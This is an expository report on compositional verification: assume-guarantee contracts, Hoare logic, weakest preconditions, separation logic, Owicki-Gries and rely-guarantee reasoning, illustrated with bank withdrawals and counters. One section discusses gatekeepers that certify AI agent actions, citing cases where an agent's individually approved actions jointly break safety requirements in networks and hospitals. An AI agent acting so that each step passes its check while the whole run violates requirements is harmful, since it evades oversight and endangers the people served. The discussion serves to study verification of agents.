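# Assume-guarantee reasoning and why verified components fail to compose

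## What it means to verify a component and to compose it

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a large system works correctly without examining the whole system at once. Engineers prove a statement about each part, write down what each proof assumes about the other parts, and then check that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. Without that final check, correct proofs about the parts may imply nothing about the whole. The method is part of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or circuit can and cannot do. Computer scientists developed the method from the late 1970s onward, mainly for programs and circuits whose parts run at the same time.

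For example, a bank account holds 100 dollars, and the bank's rule is that the balance must never fall below zero. Two copies of a withdrawal program, A and B, can each take out 60 dollars. Each copy first checks that the balance is at least 60 and, if it is, subtracts 60 in a second step. A programmer can prove in two lines that each copy respects the rule, because it subtracts only after a successful check, and subtracting 60 from a number that is at least 60 cannot give a negative result. But when the two run together, both can check the balance and find 100 before either subtracts. A then subtracts 60, leaving 40, and B subtracts 60, leaving minus 20.

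The arithmetic in both proofs is correct, but each proof assumes that the balance does not drop between the check and the subtraction. That assumption holds when either program runs alone, but fails when the other copy can subtract from the balance in between.

### The basic terms

A *component* is any part of a system that someone verifies separately, such as program A. Its *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it. A's environment is program B, the operating system and the computer's memory. A *state* is a description of the system at one instant, such as "balance 100, A has checked, B has not". A *trace* is the record of states in one run. Lamport (2026) illustrates states and traces in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until they are equal.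 For 12 and 16, the trace is (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4), and the answer is 4.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a component or system must do, such as "the balance is never negative". To verify a system is to prove that every possible trace satisfies its specification. Lamport would be happy, as a user, with a program that does the right thing 99.99% of the time, and testing can make many programs that reliable. Testing can't do this for most programs whose parts run at the same time, because the order of the parts' steps varies from run to run and tests reach only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Such a program can run correctly for years and then start failing often after a small change to the hardware or to another program on the same machine. The withdrawal programs fail only when both checks come before either subtraction, so a tester might wait a long time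 to see a failure.

An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In Euclid's algorithm, the greatest common divisor of the two current numbers always equals that of the two original numbers. This is true at the start because the current numbers are the original ones. Subtracting the smaller number from the larger keeps it true, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, and any number that divides the difference and the smaller number also divides the larger. When the two numbers become equal, their greatest common divisor is their common value, so the answer is right. Checking the start and a single step is enough to prove an invariant for traces of every length, which is why verification relies on invariants so heavily.

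An *assumption* is what a component's proof takes for granted about the environment. A *guarantee* is what the component provably does as long as the assumption holds. The pair is called a *contract*, and contracts now have their own formal theory. Program A's assumption is that nothing else lowers the balance between A's check and A's subtraction, and its guarantee is that A never makes the balance negative. Every useful component needs some assumption about its environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit whose input wires should carry a 0 or a 1. If the voltage on one of those wires is halfway between the two, the output may fall outside its intended range.

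An assumption does not constrain the environment. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) describes a keyboard system whose proof assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The user can still press two keys, but the contract then guarantees nothing. Formally, a trace satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds in it or the assumption fails in it. Any component, however it behaves, therefore satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds.

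In the run that ends at minus 20, A's assumption holds, and A meets its guarantee by leaving 40 in the account. B's assumption fails because A subtracts between B's check and B's subtraction, so B's contract requires nothing of B. Under this definition, both components satisfy their contracts even though the run breaks the bank's rule.

The bank lacks an argument that its components' assumptions hold. Abadi and Lamport call this kind of problem the fundamental one in composing specifications, and their principle for solving it has three conditions. Every component must satisfy its contract. The guarantees together must imply what the whole system has to do. Each component's assumption must follow from the other components' guarantees and whatever the whole system may assume about the outside world. The bank fails the third condition because B's assumption about when anyone else may lower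 the balance does not follow from A's guarantee about how low A can push it.

### Safety and liveness

Even when all three conditions hold, the conclusion can be false, depending on whether the properties involved are safety or liveness properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this distinction precise.

A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. If a trace violates it, then some finite beginning of that trace has no continuation that satisfies the property. "The balance is never negative" and "the system serves requests in the order they arrive" are safety properties. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it. "The program eventually stops" and "every request eventually gets an answer" are liveness properties. An observer cannot detect a violation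 in a finite time, because a request that has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, defined as a set of traces, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" splits into "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops". An invariant can prove the first, but the second needs a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever. In Euclid's algorithm, the sum of the two numbers is such a quantity. It goes 28, 16, 12, 8 in the trace above, and because it must remain a positive integer, the subtractions have to end.

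Safety properties alone are not enough, because a system that does nothing satisfies any of them. For example, a withdrawal program that never pays out money keeps the balance above zero but is useless.

A small example from Abadi and Lamport shows why the distinction matters for composition. Take two boxes, with the output of each wired to the input of the other. The first box sends a "1" only after it has received a "2". The second sends a "2" only after it has received a "1". Consider first a pair of contracts about what never happens:

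- The first box never sends a "1", assuming that it never receives a "2".
- The second box never sends a "2", assuming that it never receives a "1".

Both boxes satisfy their contracts, and each guarantee is exactly the other's assumption. The conclusion that neither message is ever sent is correct. The same reasoning fails when "never" is replaced with "eventually" throughout. The first box then guarantees that it eventually sends a "1", assuming that it eventually receives a "2", and the second guarantees that it eventually sends a "2", assuming that it eventually receives a "1". Both boxes satisfy these contracts too, and each guarantee is again the other's assumption, but it doesn't follow that both messages eventually arrive, because the two boxes can satisfy their contracts without ever sending anything, and that is how they behave.

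The argument is circular in both cases, but Abadi and Lamport explain why it works in the first by considering when violations occur. For "never" to fail, one box would have to be the first to send a forbidden message, before its own assumption had failed, and its contract rules that out. Violations of "eventually" are, in their phrase, "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant", so there is no first offender and the argument fails. The main theorem of the 1993 paper therefore requires the assumptions to be safety properties, while the guarantees may include liveness. Much of the later work on proof rules concerns that restriction.

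### Sequential, parallel and layered composition

*Composition* means putting components together, and there are three ways to do it.

In sequential composition, one component runs after another. If program A finishes before program B starts, B finds 40 dollars, so its check fails and the rule still holds. B depends on A only for a fact about the state at handover. The assumption is then a *precondition*, which must be true before a step runs, and the guarantee is a *postcondition*, which is true after it.

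In parallel composition, components run at the same time, so a fact about the moment of handover is no longer enough. Abadi and Lamport split Euclid's algorithm between two processes. One holds the number *a* and subtracts *b* from it whenever *a* is larger; the other does the reverse. Suppose the first process cannot read both numbers in one indivisible action, so it copies *b* into private memory, compares *a* with the copy, and subtracts the copy. If *a* is 12 and *b* changes from 8 to 6 after being copied, the process still subtracts 8 and leaves 4, where its specification calls for 6. Taken alone, then, the process does not meet its specification, but it does under the assumption that *b* never changes while *a* is larger. Showing that the two components fit together therefore takes an argument about both. The second process satisfies the assumption even if it too works from a private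 copy. Since *a* never increases, an old copy of *a* is at least as large as *a* itself, so while *a* exceeds *b* the second process finds nothing to subtract.

Layered composition puts one component on top of another, as a program sits on an operating system and the operating system on hardware. Lamport points out that Euclid's algorithm will not give the right answer if the operating system can change the two numbers arbitrarily. A proof about the upper layer normally treats the lower one as an ideal machine, on which a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. Somebody then has to prove that the real lower layer can replace the ideal one without breaking anything that relied on it, a relation called *refinement*.

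### Why verify in parts

One reason is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. A model checker, a program that verifies a system by searching the states it can reach, takes longer the more states there are. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) note in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* that *n* processes, each of size at most *K*, may together have size *K* to the power *n*. The sizes multiply because any state of one process may occur alongside any state of another. Ten components with ten states each give up to 10^10 combined states, which a checker that covers a million states a second would finish in under three hours. With twenty such components, it could need about three million years. Researchers call this state explosion. A faster computer barely helps, because each added component can multiply the work by ten.

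Ten separate checks of ten states each cover only a hundred states in total, but this understates the work because each component needs an environment to run in. *Assume-guarantee reasoning with local specifications* (Lomuscio, Strulo and colleagues, 2012) explains that the checker usually runs each component against an abstract environment, a simplified stand-in for the rest of the system. This saves work only while the stand-in stays simple, and the paper cites several studies in which the assumptions grew too large to handle. Its own remedy relies on each component typically interacting directly with only a few neighbors. Namjoshi and Trefler warn that finding the right assumption can also be far from easy.

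The other reason is that different people build the parts at different times. A team that splits up its own design can look up what each component needs from the rest. Abadi and Lamport contrast this with a component built for reuse, whose makers do not know where it will be used. Its makers have to write out its assumption in full, because whoever installs it later will have little else to rely on.

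Lamport, who helped to invent these rules, doubts that they are often worth using, and subtitled an earlier paper, *Composition*, "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". In the 2026 book, Lamport argues that anyone who splits a proof by component could rearrange the same steps into an ordinary proof of the whole, and that deciding to split in advance may rule out a better proof. The one good reason to split a design, in Lamport's view, is that an automatic tool may be able to handle the components but not the whole. Lamport also writes that reusable components with precise specifications and complicated interactions with their surroundings "do not seem to exist now". This objection is strong when one team holds the entire design, but much weaker when nobody has the whole design to verify.

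### The same question about an AI agent

An AI agent that acts in the world is an example of that second kind. Several proposals would place a *gatekeeper* in front of such a system, which would allow an action only if it came with a valid certificate. A certificate is a proof or a checked bound stating that the action is acceptable in the current situation. When the gatekeeper checks the first action, the rest of the run has not happened yet. Each action is a component, and the actions before and after it are part of its environment.

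*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026), which sets out research problems rather than experiments, describes how separate checks could fail. In one example, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the portion reserved for public safety. Each reallocation passes its local check, but together they make the network miss its required recovery time. In another, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each of them justified, but as a group they violate the observation period the care pathway requires. Neither example involves an attacker. To judge whether the whole run is safe, one therefore has to ask what each certificate must state about the other actions, and who checks that those statements are true.

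## Hoare logic and the assertion needed between two steps

Hoare logic is the standard way to reason about sequential composition, where one step finishes before the next begins. Tony Hoare set out its rules for program text in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), adapting a method Robert Floyd had devised for flowcharts. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the idea back to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, who proposed that programmers write down "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually" and derive the correctness of the whole program from them.

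### Triples and the rules for joining them

An assertion is a statement about a program's variables, such as "the balance is at least 60", that is true or false in any state. A *Hoare triple*, written `{P} S {Q}`, means that if the precondition P is true when the program S starts, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end.

The precondition of an assignment comes from substituting the assigned expression for the variable in the postcondition. For example, `b := b − 60` lowers the balance b by 60. If the postcondition is b ≥ 0, replacing b with b − 60 gives b − 60 ≥ 0, or b ≥ 60, so `{b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 0}` is a correct triple. The substitution works because the new b equals the old b − 60, so anything true of the new b was already true of b − 60 before the assignment.

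Two more of Hoare's rules build larger proofs from smaller ones:

- Composition: from `{P} S₁ {R}` and `{R} S₂ {T}`, infer `{P} S₁; S₂ {T}`. The semicolon means "then".
- Consequence: from `{P} S {Q}`, infer `{P′} S {Q′}`, as long as P′ implies P and Q implies Q′.

The R in the composition rule is the *intermediate assertion*, which the first step establishes and the second step needs. The rule requires the same R in both triples, but two people who write their triples separately will seldom choose the same one. Given `{P} S₁ {Q}` and `{R} S₂ {T}`, the consequence rule lets a proof weaken Q to R if Q implies R, and then compose the two steps. If Q does not imply R, there is some state in which Q is true and R is false. The first triple allows S₁ to stop in that state, and the second triple does not constrain what S₂ does from there.

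### Two withdrawals

The account again holds 100 dollars, in whole dollars, and its balance must never fall below 0. This time the two withdrawals run one after the other. Neither withdrawal checks the balance. A checker reads it beforehand and approves any withdrawal whose precondition holds, using the triple `{b ≥ 60} b := b − 60 {b ≥ 0}` as the certificate.

A customer with a balance of 100 submits two withdrawals of 60 together. The checker reads the balance as 100, which is at least 60, and approves both. The first withdrawal leaves 40 and the second leaves −20.

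Nothing ran concurrently, and both certificates are correct. The checker wrongly compared the second precondition with the balance at approval instead of the balance the first withdrawal would leave. The two triples compose only if b ≥ 0 implies b ≥ 60, which is false for every balance from 0 to 59, including the 40 dollars left after the first withdrawal.

The obvious repair is a stronger first postcondition, but none exists for the precondition b ≥ 60. Starting from 60 leaves 0, starting from 61 leaves 1, and so on, so every balance from 0 upward is a possible result. What the triple has lost is the fact that the account held 100. To keep it, let n stand for the starting balance, whatever it is:

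`{b = n} b := b − 60 {b = n − 60}`

The substitution confirms this triple, since b − 60 = n − 60 is the same as b = n. The second withdrawal's precondition now follows if n − 60 is at least 60, so the two withdrawals need a starting balance of at least 120. With n = 100, the checker would have to show that 40 is at least 60, and the check fails before any money has moved.

A sequence can be safe even if its triples don't join. With a starting balance of 200 dollars, two withdrawals are harmless, but the original triples still don't join because the first establishes only b ≥ 0. A checker that had only those triples would have to reject a safe request.

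Exact postconditions make subroutines harder to replace. Hoare notes that a programmer can replace any subroutine with another that meets the same specification. Suppose the bank switches to a withdrawal routine that also charges a one-dollar fee whenever the account can cover it. The new routine still satisfies the original triple, but it violates the exact one and invalidates every proof that relies on it. A postcondition of b ≥ n − 61 would allow either routine, but the pair would then need a starting balance of 121 dollars. Choosing a postcondition therefore means guessing how much information the proofs of later steps will need and how much the step itself might change.

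### Working backward from the goal

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, showed how to calculate the right precondition. The *weakest precondition* of a program S for a postcondition Q, written wp(S, Q), is true in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with Q true. A precondition in Hoare logic only has to be sufficient, so b ≥ 1000 is correct for one withdrawal, but the weakest precondition is b ≥ 60 because it must also be necessary.

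For a sequence, the rule is wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)). The calculation starts at the end and moves back one step at a time. For the two withdrawals:

1. After both, the goal is b ≥ 0.
2. Before the second, substitution gives b − 60 ≥ 0, so b ≥ 60.
3. Before the first, it gives b − 60 ≥ 60, so b ≥ 120.

Each further withdrawal adds another 60. Ten of them need 600 dollars, although each one alone needs only 60.

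Working backward requires knowing the whole sequence in advance. A checker that receives one step at a time has to work forward, computing the states that the first step can reach and checking them against the next step's precondition. The exact description of those states is called the *strongest postcondition*. Starting from 100 dollars, the forward checker allows the first withdrawal, computes that the balance will be 40, and refuses the second. The backward checker refuses the pair before either withdrawal happens. If the withdrawals are two installments on something worthless until fully paid for, the forward checker has let the customer spend 60 dollars and get nothing of value. The same choice between forward and backward checking applies to an AI agent's tool calls once each call has a triple.

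### Steps that repeat

In a loop, a step follows itself, possibly thousands of times, so its postcondition has to imply its own precondition. The invariant is the assertion that makes this work. Hoare's rule for loops uses a single check. If the body S preserves P whenever the loop's test B is true, then P still holds after any number of repetitions, and B is false when the loop ends:

from `{P and B} S {P}`, infer `{P} while B do S {P and not B}`.

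The loop `while b ≥ 60 do b := b − 60` withdraws 60 dollars for as long as the balance allows. Its invariant is b ≥ 0. That assertion was too weak to connect two withdrawals with no test between them, but the loop's test establishes the required b ≥ 60 before each withdrawal.

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q of 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. Dividing 17 by 5 takes the pair (r, q) through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and the equation holds at every stage. Two of the formal proof's twelve lines are facts of arithmetic, and each of the other ten applies one of Hoare's rules. Only finding the invariant calls for insight, and Dijkstra likewise thought that designing a loop required "invention".

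### Whether a suitable assertion always exists

Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, showed that, with two provisos, an intermediate assertion exists whenever two steps are correct together, even if nobody can find it.

Suppose the triple `{P} S₁; S₂ {T}` is true. Let Q describe exactly the states in which S₁ can stop after starting from P. Then `{P} S₁ {Q}` is true by definition. `{Q} S₂ {T}` is also true, because any run of S₂ that started in Q and ended outside T would complete a run of the whole program from P to a state outside T, which the original triple rules out. The intermediate assertion therefore always exists as a set of states.

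The first condition is that the language used for writing assertions can express that set. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication can, but Cook shows that arithmetic with addition alone cannot. For example, a program can produce the square numbers using only addition and a loop, but no formula built from addition and comparison describes exactly the square numbers.

The second proviso concerns implications such as "Q implies R", which the consequence rule assumes. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no system of axioms proves every truth of arithmetic, so some true implications may have no proof. Cook avoids this difficulty by assuming that every true assertion can be used in a proof. The result is called *relative completeness* because any remaining gaps come from the language and logic of the assertions, not from Hoare's rules for programs. Cook proved it for a small language without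 recursive procedures (procedures that call themselves).

The theorem shows that when two certificates fail to join, the fault is in the assertions rather than in the rules. This is of limited practical help, because the Q in Cook's proof can be as complicated as S₁ itself, and a useful assertion has to be simpler than the program it summarizes. Finding such an assertion is hard enough that researchers now use algorithms and AI models to search for candidates.

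The rules also need proof. Cook reports that published rules for procedure calls "often (in fact usually)" had technical bugs, as did earlier versions of his own paper. A faulty rule would let someone derive a false triple from two correct ones.

### Stating what a step leaves alone

Suppose the account starts with 200 dollars, and the bank inserts a logging step between the two withdrawals. The step's triple is `{true} log {the log has a new line}`, where "true" means that the step can start in any state. After the first withdrawal the balance is 140, more than enough for the second. But the logging step's postcondition does not constrain the balance, so even a logging routine that emptied the account would satisfy the triple. The proof fails because the postcondition does not imply b ≥ 60, the precondition of the second withdrawal.

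The bank could add "and b is unchanged" to the postcondition. It would then have to add the same for every other account, every customer's address and everything else in the computer's memory. Early AI researchers called this the *frame problem*: how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it doesn't.

Many specification languages have a "modifies" clause, which lists what a step may change and implies that it changes nothing else. A proof can then use the *rule of constancy* to infer `{p and r} c {q and r}` from `{p} c {q}`, as long as the command c modifies no variable that appears in r. For example, if b ≥ 60 holds before the logging step and that step modifies only the log, then b ≥ 60 still holds afterward.

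Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), describes this rule as vital for scaling proofs up, then shows how it fails when programs access data through memory addresses. Suppose the command c stores 4 in the memory cell at address x, and r is the assertion that the cell at address y contains 3. The command changes neither the variable x nor the variable y, so the rule implies that r still holds afterward. But if x and y are the same address, the cell at y now contains 4, so r is false.

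A proof can rule out such overlaps explicitly, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Ten lists that must not share memory form 45 pairs to keep apart. Separation logic, which Reynolds developed with Peter O'Hearn and others, builds the requirement into a new connective. The assertion `p ∗ r` is true when the memory in question splits into two parts with no cell in common, with p true of one part and r true of the other. O'Hearn's *frame rule* then replaces the rule of constancy:

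from `{p} c {q}`, infer `{p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}`, as long as c modifies no variable that occurs free in r.

"Free" excludes placeholder variables, such as the k in "for every k". The side condition is still necessary because the connective separates only memory cells, and the program's variables are stored outside those cells. Let r be "the cell at address x contains 3", and let c be the assignment `x := 5`. The command touches no memory cell, but afterward x refers to the cell at address 5, which may not contain 3, so r may be false.

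The frame rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that the program, started in a state that satisfies its precondition, never tries to use a cell that isn't there. If c ran with only the cells that p describes and needed any other existing cell, it would crash, and the triple would be false. A proof of the triple therefore shows that c uses only the cells that p describes and any new ones it allocates. O'Hearn calls these cells the command's *footprint*. When c runs in a larger memory, everything outside the footprint stays as it was. Leaving the balance's cell out of the precondition is therefore enough to prove that the step did not change it, whereas in Hoare's original logic a postcondition that omits the balance leaves open what happened to it.

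This works only when the parts are separate. Reynolds gives the example of a procedure that copies a tree by copying its left half and then its right half. Suppose the two halves share some cells. A natural specification for each call is that the original still represents the same expression afterward and that a fresh copy exists. That specification would allow the first call to rearrange the shared cells, as long as the left half still represented the same expression. The right half might then represent a different expression when the second call reached it. The real procedure rearranges nothing, but its specification does not rule that out, so the first call's postcondition fails to imply the second call's precondition. Reynolds suggests strengthening the specification so that every property of the existing memory that held before the call still holds after it.

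Reading raises a milder version of the problem. If the logging step copies the balance into the log, the balance's cell is part of its footprint, and the basic frame rule can no longer carry b ≥ 60 across the step. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg designed a logic in which each step's specification lists separately which regions of memory it may write, read and allocate. Their frame rule lets a step read the data that a preserved fact depends on, so b ≥ 60 would still hold after the logging step read the balance.

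### What a triple leaves out

Hoare's triples do not cover termination, so a program that runs forever satisfies every triple, whatever its postcondition. Hoare's division program never stops when y is 0, because subtracting 0 leaves the remainder unchanged, yet its twelve-line proof is valid for that case too. Such a proof establishes *partial correctness*, while a proof of *total correctness* also shows that the program finishes. To prove total correctness for the division program, Apt and Olderog assume that y is greater than 0 and use r as the decreasing quantity. Dijkstra's weakest preconditions include termination by definition. Infinite loops aside, Hoare thought it probably better to prove that a program is correct if it finishes, and to rely on the machine to give a warning if it ran out of memory or time. Under partial correctness, the triple for two steps in sequence can be valid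 even though the second step may never run.

A triple also describes only the states before and after a program runs. Suppose a program withdraws 60 dollars and then deposits 60. The triple `{b ≥ 0} b := b − 60; b := b + 60 {b ≥ 0}` is correct, and Dijkstra's calculation gives b ≥ 0 as the weakest precondition. But if the balance starts at 10, it drops to −50 after the withdrawal, which breaks the bank's rule that the balance must *never* fall below 0. Requiring the assertion b ≥ 0 between the two steps would catch this, but not a single step that dipped below zero and recovered before it finished.

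Hoare listed parallel execution among the things his 1969 rules did not cover. The composition rule treats the state at the end of the first step as the state at the start of the second, which is wrong if another process can withdraw money in between.

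## Interference between concurrent components

Suppose a shared counter x holds 0 and two processes, A and B, each add one to it. Neither can do this in a single indivisible step. A copies x into a private variable s and then writes s + 1 back to x. B does the same with a private variable t. A short Hoare proof shows that A adds one to the counter, whatever its starting value n:

`{x = n} s := x {x = n and s = n} x := s + 1 {x = n + 1}`

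The proof for B is identical, with t in place of s. If A finishes before B starts, the two triples join and the counter ends at 2. But the steps can also interleave:

1. A copies 0 into s.
2. B copies 0 into t.
3. A writes 1 to x.
4. B writes 1 to x.

The counter ends at 1, so one update is lost. The four steps can occur in six orders, and four of them lose an update. In the order above, B's proof fails at step 3, when A's write makes B's intermediate assertion (x = 0 and t = 0) false. That assertion was true after step 2. If B writes before A, A's proof fails in the same way. As with the two bank withdrawals, each proof holds only if its process runs alone.

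More careful preconditions and postconditions would not account for interference. The programs `x := x + 2` and `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` satisfy exactly the same Hoare triples, but they can behave differently when another process runs beside them. If x starts at 0 and the other process doubles x, with every assignment indivisible, only the second program can end with x at 3, because the doubling can happen between its two assignments. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), a textbook, therefore defines the meaning of a process by how both the process and its environment may change the memory during a run.

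### Checking every assertion against every step

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, kept the separate Hoare proofs and added a test. Let R be an assertion in one process's proof, let T be an indivisible step of the other process, and let pre(T) be the assertion just before T in that other process's proof. R survives T if this triple is valid:

`{R and pre(T)} T {R}`

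The proofs are *interference-free* if every assertion in each one stays true after every step of the other process. Then, if both preconditions hold when the parallel program starts, both postconditions hold when it finishes. The proofs for the counter are not interference-free, because A's write makes B's assertion that x = 0 false.

A failed test means that either the program is wrong or the proof asserts too much. In the paper's first example, x starts at 0, one process adds 1 to it and the other adds 2, each in one indivisible step. The second process could falsify the assertion x = 0 before the first addition, but it cannot falsify "x = 0 or x = 2". The assertion after the first process's addition is "x = 1 or x = 3". For the second process, the assertions are "x = 0 or x = 1" before its step and "x = 2 or x = 3" after it. Four checks confirm that neither process can falsify the other's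 assertions, and only x = 3 satisfies both final assertions.

In a straight-line program, a process with m steps has m + 1 assertions, and each must stay true after any of the m steps of every other process. k processes therefore need k(k − 1)m(m + 1) checks. Ten processes of ten steps each need 9,900 checks, whereas their steps can interleave in about 10^92 orders. Many of the checks are trivial. When Owicki and Gries verified a program in which two processes search the even and odd positions of an array, only one assignment in each process could affect the other's assertions.

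### Why the proofs need auxiliary variables

Changing the 2 to a 1 in that first example makes the proof harder. *Owicki–Gries Logic for Timestamp Semantics* (2025) compares the two programs and explains that when both processes add 1, you can no longer tell from the value of x which of them has run.

Both processes' preconditions must allow x = 0. Under the interference test, each precondition must also remain true after the other process increments x from 0 to 1, so both must allow 1. By the same argument they must allow 2, then 3, and so on. Such a proof can therefore establish nothing stronger than x ≥ 1, although x always ends at 2.

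Owicki and Gries solved this with *auxiliary variables*, which exist only for the proof. Let a and b start at 0, and let each process set its own variable to 1 in the same indivisible step that increments x. Both proofs can then use the assertion x = a + b throughout. A's proof also has a = 0 before A's step and a = 1 after it. B's step increases x and b together and does not change a, so all of A's assertions remain true. When both processes have finished, a and b are both 1, so x is 2. The program never uses a or b to compute anything else, so deleting them does not change how it runs.

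The auxiliary variables record how far each process has got. In *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control*, Lamport prefers assertions that refer directly to the other process's position in its code. Either way, A's proof contains a fact about B's progress. People long chose auxiliary variables by hand, but *The Ghosts of Empires* (2025) describes how a verification tool can compute them.

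The bigger drawback is that nobody can run the interference test until all the code exists. Apt and Olderog call the method non-compositional because the correctness of the whole does not follow from the specifications of the parts. Adding an eleventh ten-step process to the ten above would require 2,200 more checks, which would need the code and proofs of all eleven. If a check failed, a team might have to redo work it had finished months earlier.

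### Rely and guarantee conditions

Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, argued that this made the Owicki-Gries method unacceptable for developing programs. Jones's alternative was to put the interference into the specification. Current papers write such a specification as a statement with five parts:

`{p, r} c {g, q}`

Here c is the program, p its precondition and q its postcondition. The *rely condition* r describes the changes that the environment may make while c runs, and the *guarantee condition* g describes the changes that c itself may make. If c starts in a state satisfying p, and every step of the environment satisfies r, then every step of c satisfies g, and q holds if c finishes.

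The rely and guarantee are relations between the states before and after a change. A prime marks the later value, so b′ ≥ b means that the balance does not fall. Jones requires both relations to be reflexive, meaning that they allow the state to stay the same, and transitive, meaning that if they allow two changes in a row, they also allow the combined change. The environment may take any number of steps, including none, between two steps of c, and the same relation has to cover every case.

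An assertion is *stable* under r if no change that r allows can make it false. For example, b ≥ 60 is stable under b′ ≥ b, but b = 60 is not. A proof of c is an ordinary Hoare proof in which every assertion must also be stable under r and every step must satisfy g. Checking these two conditions doesn't require another process's code.

The rule for parallel composition, in its usual modern form, is:

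from `{p₁, r₁} c₁ {g₁, q₁}` and `{p₂, r₂} c₂ {g₂, q₂}`, where g₁ implies r₂ and g₂ implies r₁,

infer `{p₁ and p₂, r₁ and r₂} c₁ ∥ c₂ {g₁ or g₂, q₁ and q₂}`.

The conclusion has the same five parts as the premises, so the pair can serve as a single component in a larger system. In Jones's original version, postconditions also relate two states, and an extra invariant connects the starting state to every later one.

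### A withdrawal beside a deposit

The withdrawal program from the start of this report checks that the balance b is at least 60 and then subtracts 60 in a second step. Suppose it runs beside a deposit that adds 50 in one indivisible step. Their specifications are:

| | Withdrawal | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | b ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 |
| Rely | b′ ≥ b | if b ≥ 0, then b′ ≥ 0 |
| Guarantee | if b ≥ 0, then b′ ≥ 0 | b′ ≥ b |
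| Postcondition | b ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 |

The withdrawal's proof uses the assertions b ≥ 0 at the start, b ≥ 60 after a successful check, and b ≥ 0 at the end. All three are stable because an environment that never lowers the balance cannot make them false. The check doesn't change the balance, and the subtraction starts from at least 60, so both steps satisfy the withdrawal's guarantee. For the deposit, b ≥ 0 is stable under its rely, and adding 50 never lowers the balance. Each component's guarantee is the other's rely, so the parallel rule applies and the balance is at least 0 when both have finished. The guarantees also ensure that the balance is never negative in between.

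The pair as a whole relies on b′ ≥ b and guarantees that a non-negative balance stays non-negative. A third team can add another deposit by checking the new deposit's specification against those two relations.

The first withdrawal's guarantee allows the balance to fall from 100 to 40, which the second withdrawal's rely forbids. The rule therefore rejects the pair that overdrew the account, and it does so before anybody runs the programs. One repair is to make the check and the subtraction a single indivisible step. No other process can then act while the proof depends on b ≥ 60, so the withdrawal can rely on the same weak condition that it guarantees, and any number of such withdrawals can run together. *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) states the general law that a relation serving as both rely and guarantee passes unchanged to every process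 in a parallel composition.

The method also needs fewer checks. Ten processes of ten steps each need 110 stability checks, 100 guarantee checks and 90 implications between guarantees and relies, for a total of 300 instead of 9,900. The reasoning is circular, but it is sound because no process can be the first to break its guarantee, which is also why Abadi and Lamport's "never" contracts are sound.

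### Ownership

Most of a program's memory is not shared at any given moment, and checking it for interference is wasted effort. Concurrent separation logic extends the separating connective ∗, which splits memory into parts with no cell in common, to parallel programs. Brookes and O'Hearn (2016), in *Concurrent Separation Logic*, give its main rule:

from `{P₁} C₁ {Q₁}` and `{P₂} C₂ {Q₂}`, infer `{P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}`.

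Each process *owns* the cells that its precondition describes, and only that process may access them. A process with a valid triple accesses only its own cells, so two parallel processes cannot interfere and the rule needs no stability checks. For example, a parallel sorting program can give each half of an array to a different process, and each process can be verified without reference to the other. Brookes and O'Hearn note that the older methods would need a complicated proof that described the possible interference and then ruled it out.

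Processes that communicate must share some memory, which this logic protects with a lock. The programmer must state a *resource invariant*, an assertion about that memory that holds whenever no process has the lock. A process that takes the lock gains ownership of the memory and may assume the invariant. It can break the invariant while it holds the lock, but must restore it before releasing the lock.

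For the bank, the invariant is that the account's cell holds a balance b ≥ 0. A withdrawal takes the lock, checks that b ≥ 60, subtracts 60 and releases the lock. Nothing else can change the balance while the lock is held, so b ≥ 60 needs no stability check. If the programmer released the lock after the check and took it again before the subtraction, only b ≥ 0 would be guaranteed, which is too weak to justify subtracting 60.

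Ownership can also move between processes. Brookes and O'Hearn describe a buffer through which one process passes the address of a memory cell to another, which later frees the cell. The invariant is that a full buffer owns the cell and an empty buffer owns nothing. After the handover, the sender still has a copy of the address but owns no cells under its postcondition, so any proof in which it accesses the cell again is invalid.

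The programmer still has to find an invariant that is strong enough. Locking the shared counter prevents lost updates, but the invariant "x is at least 0" does not prove that x ends at 2. That proof again needs the invariant x = a + b, where the auxiliary variables a and b record which processes have finished. Reynolds found that the logic could prove false statements if it allowed arbitrary invariants together with Hoare logic's usual rule for combining two postconditions of one program. The original logic therefore accepts only invariants that pick out one definite portion of memory.

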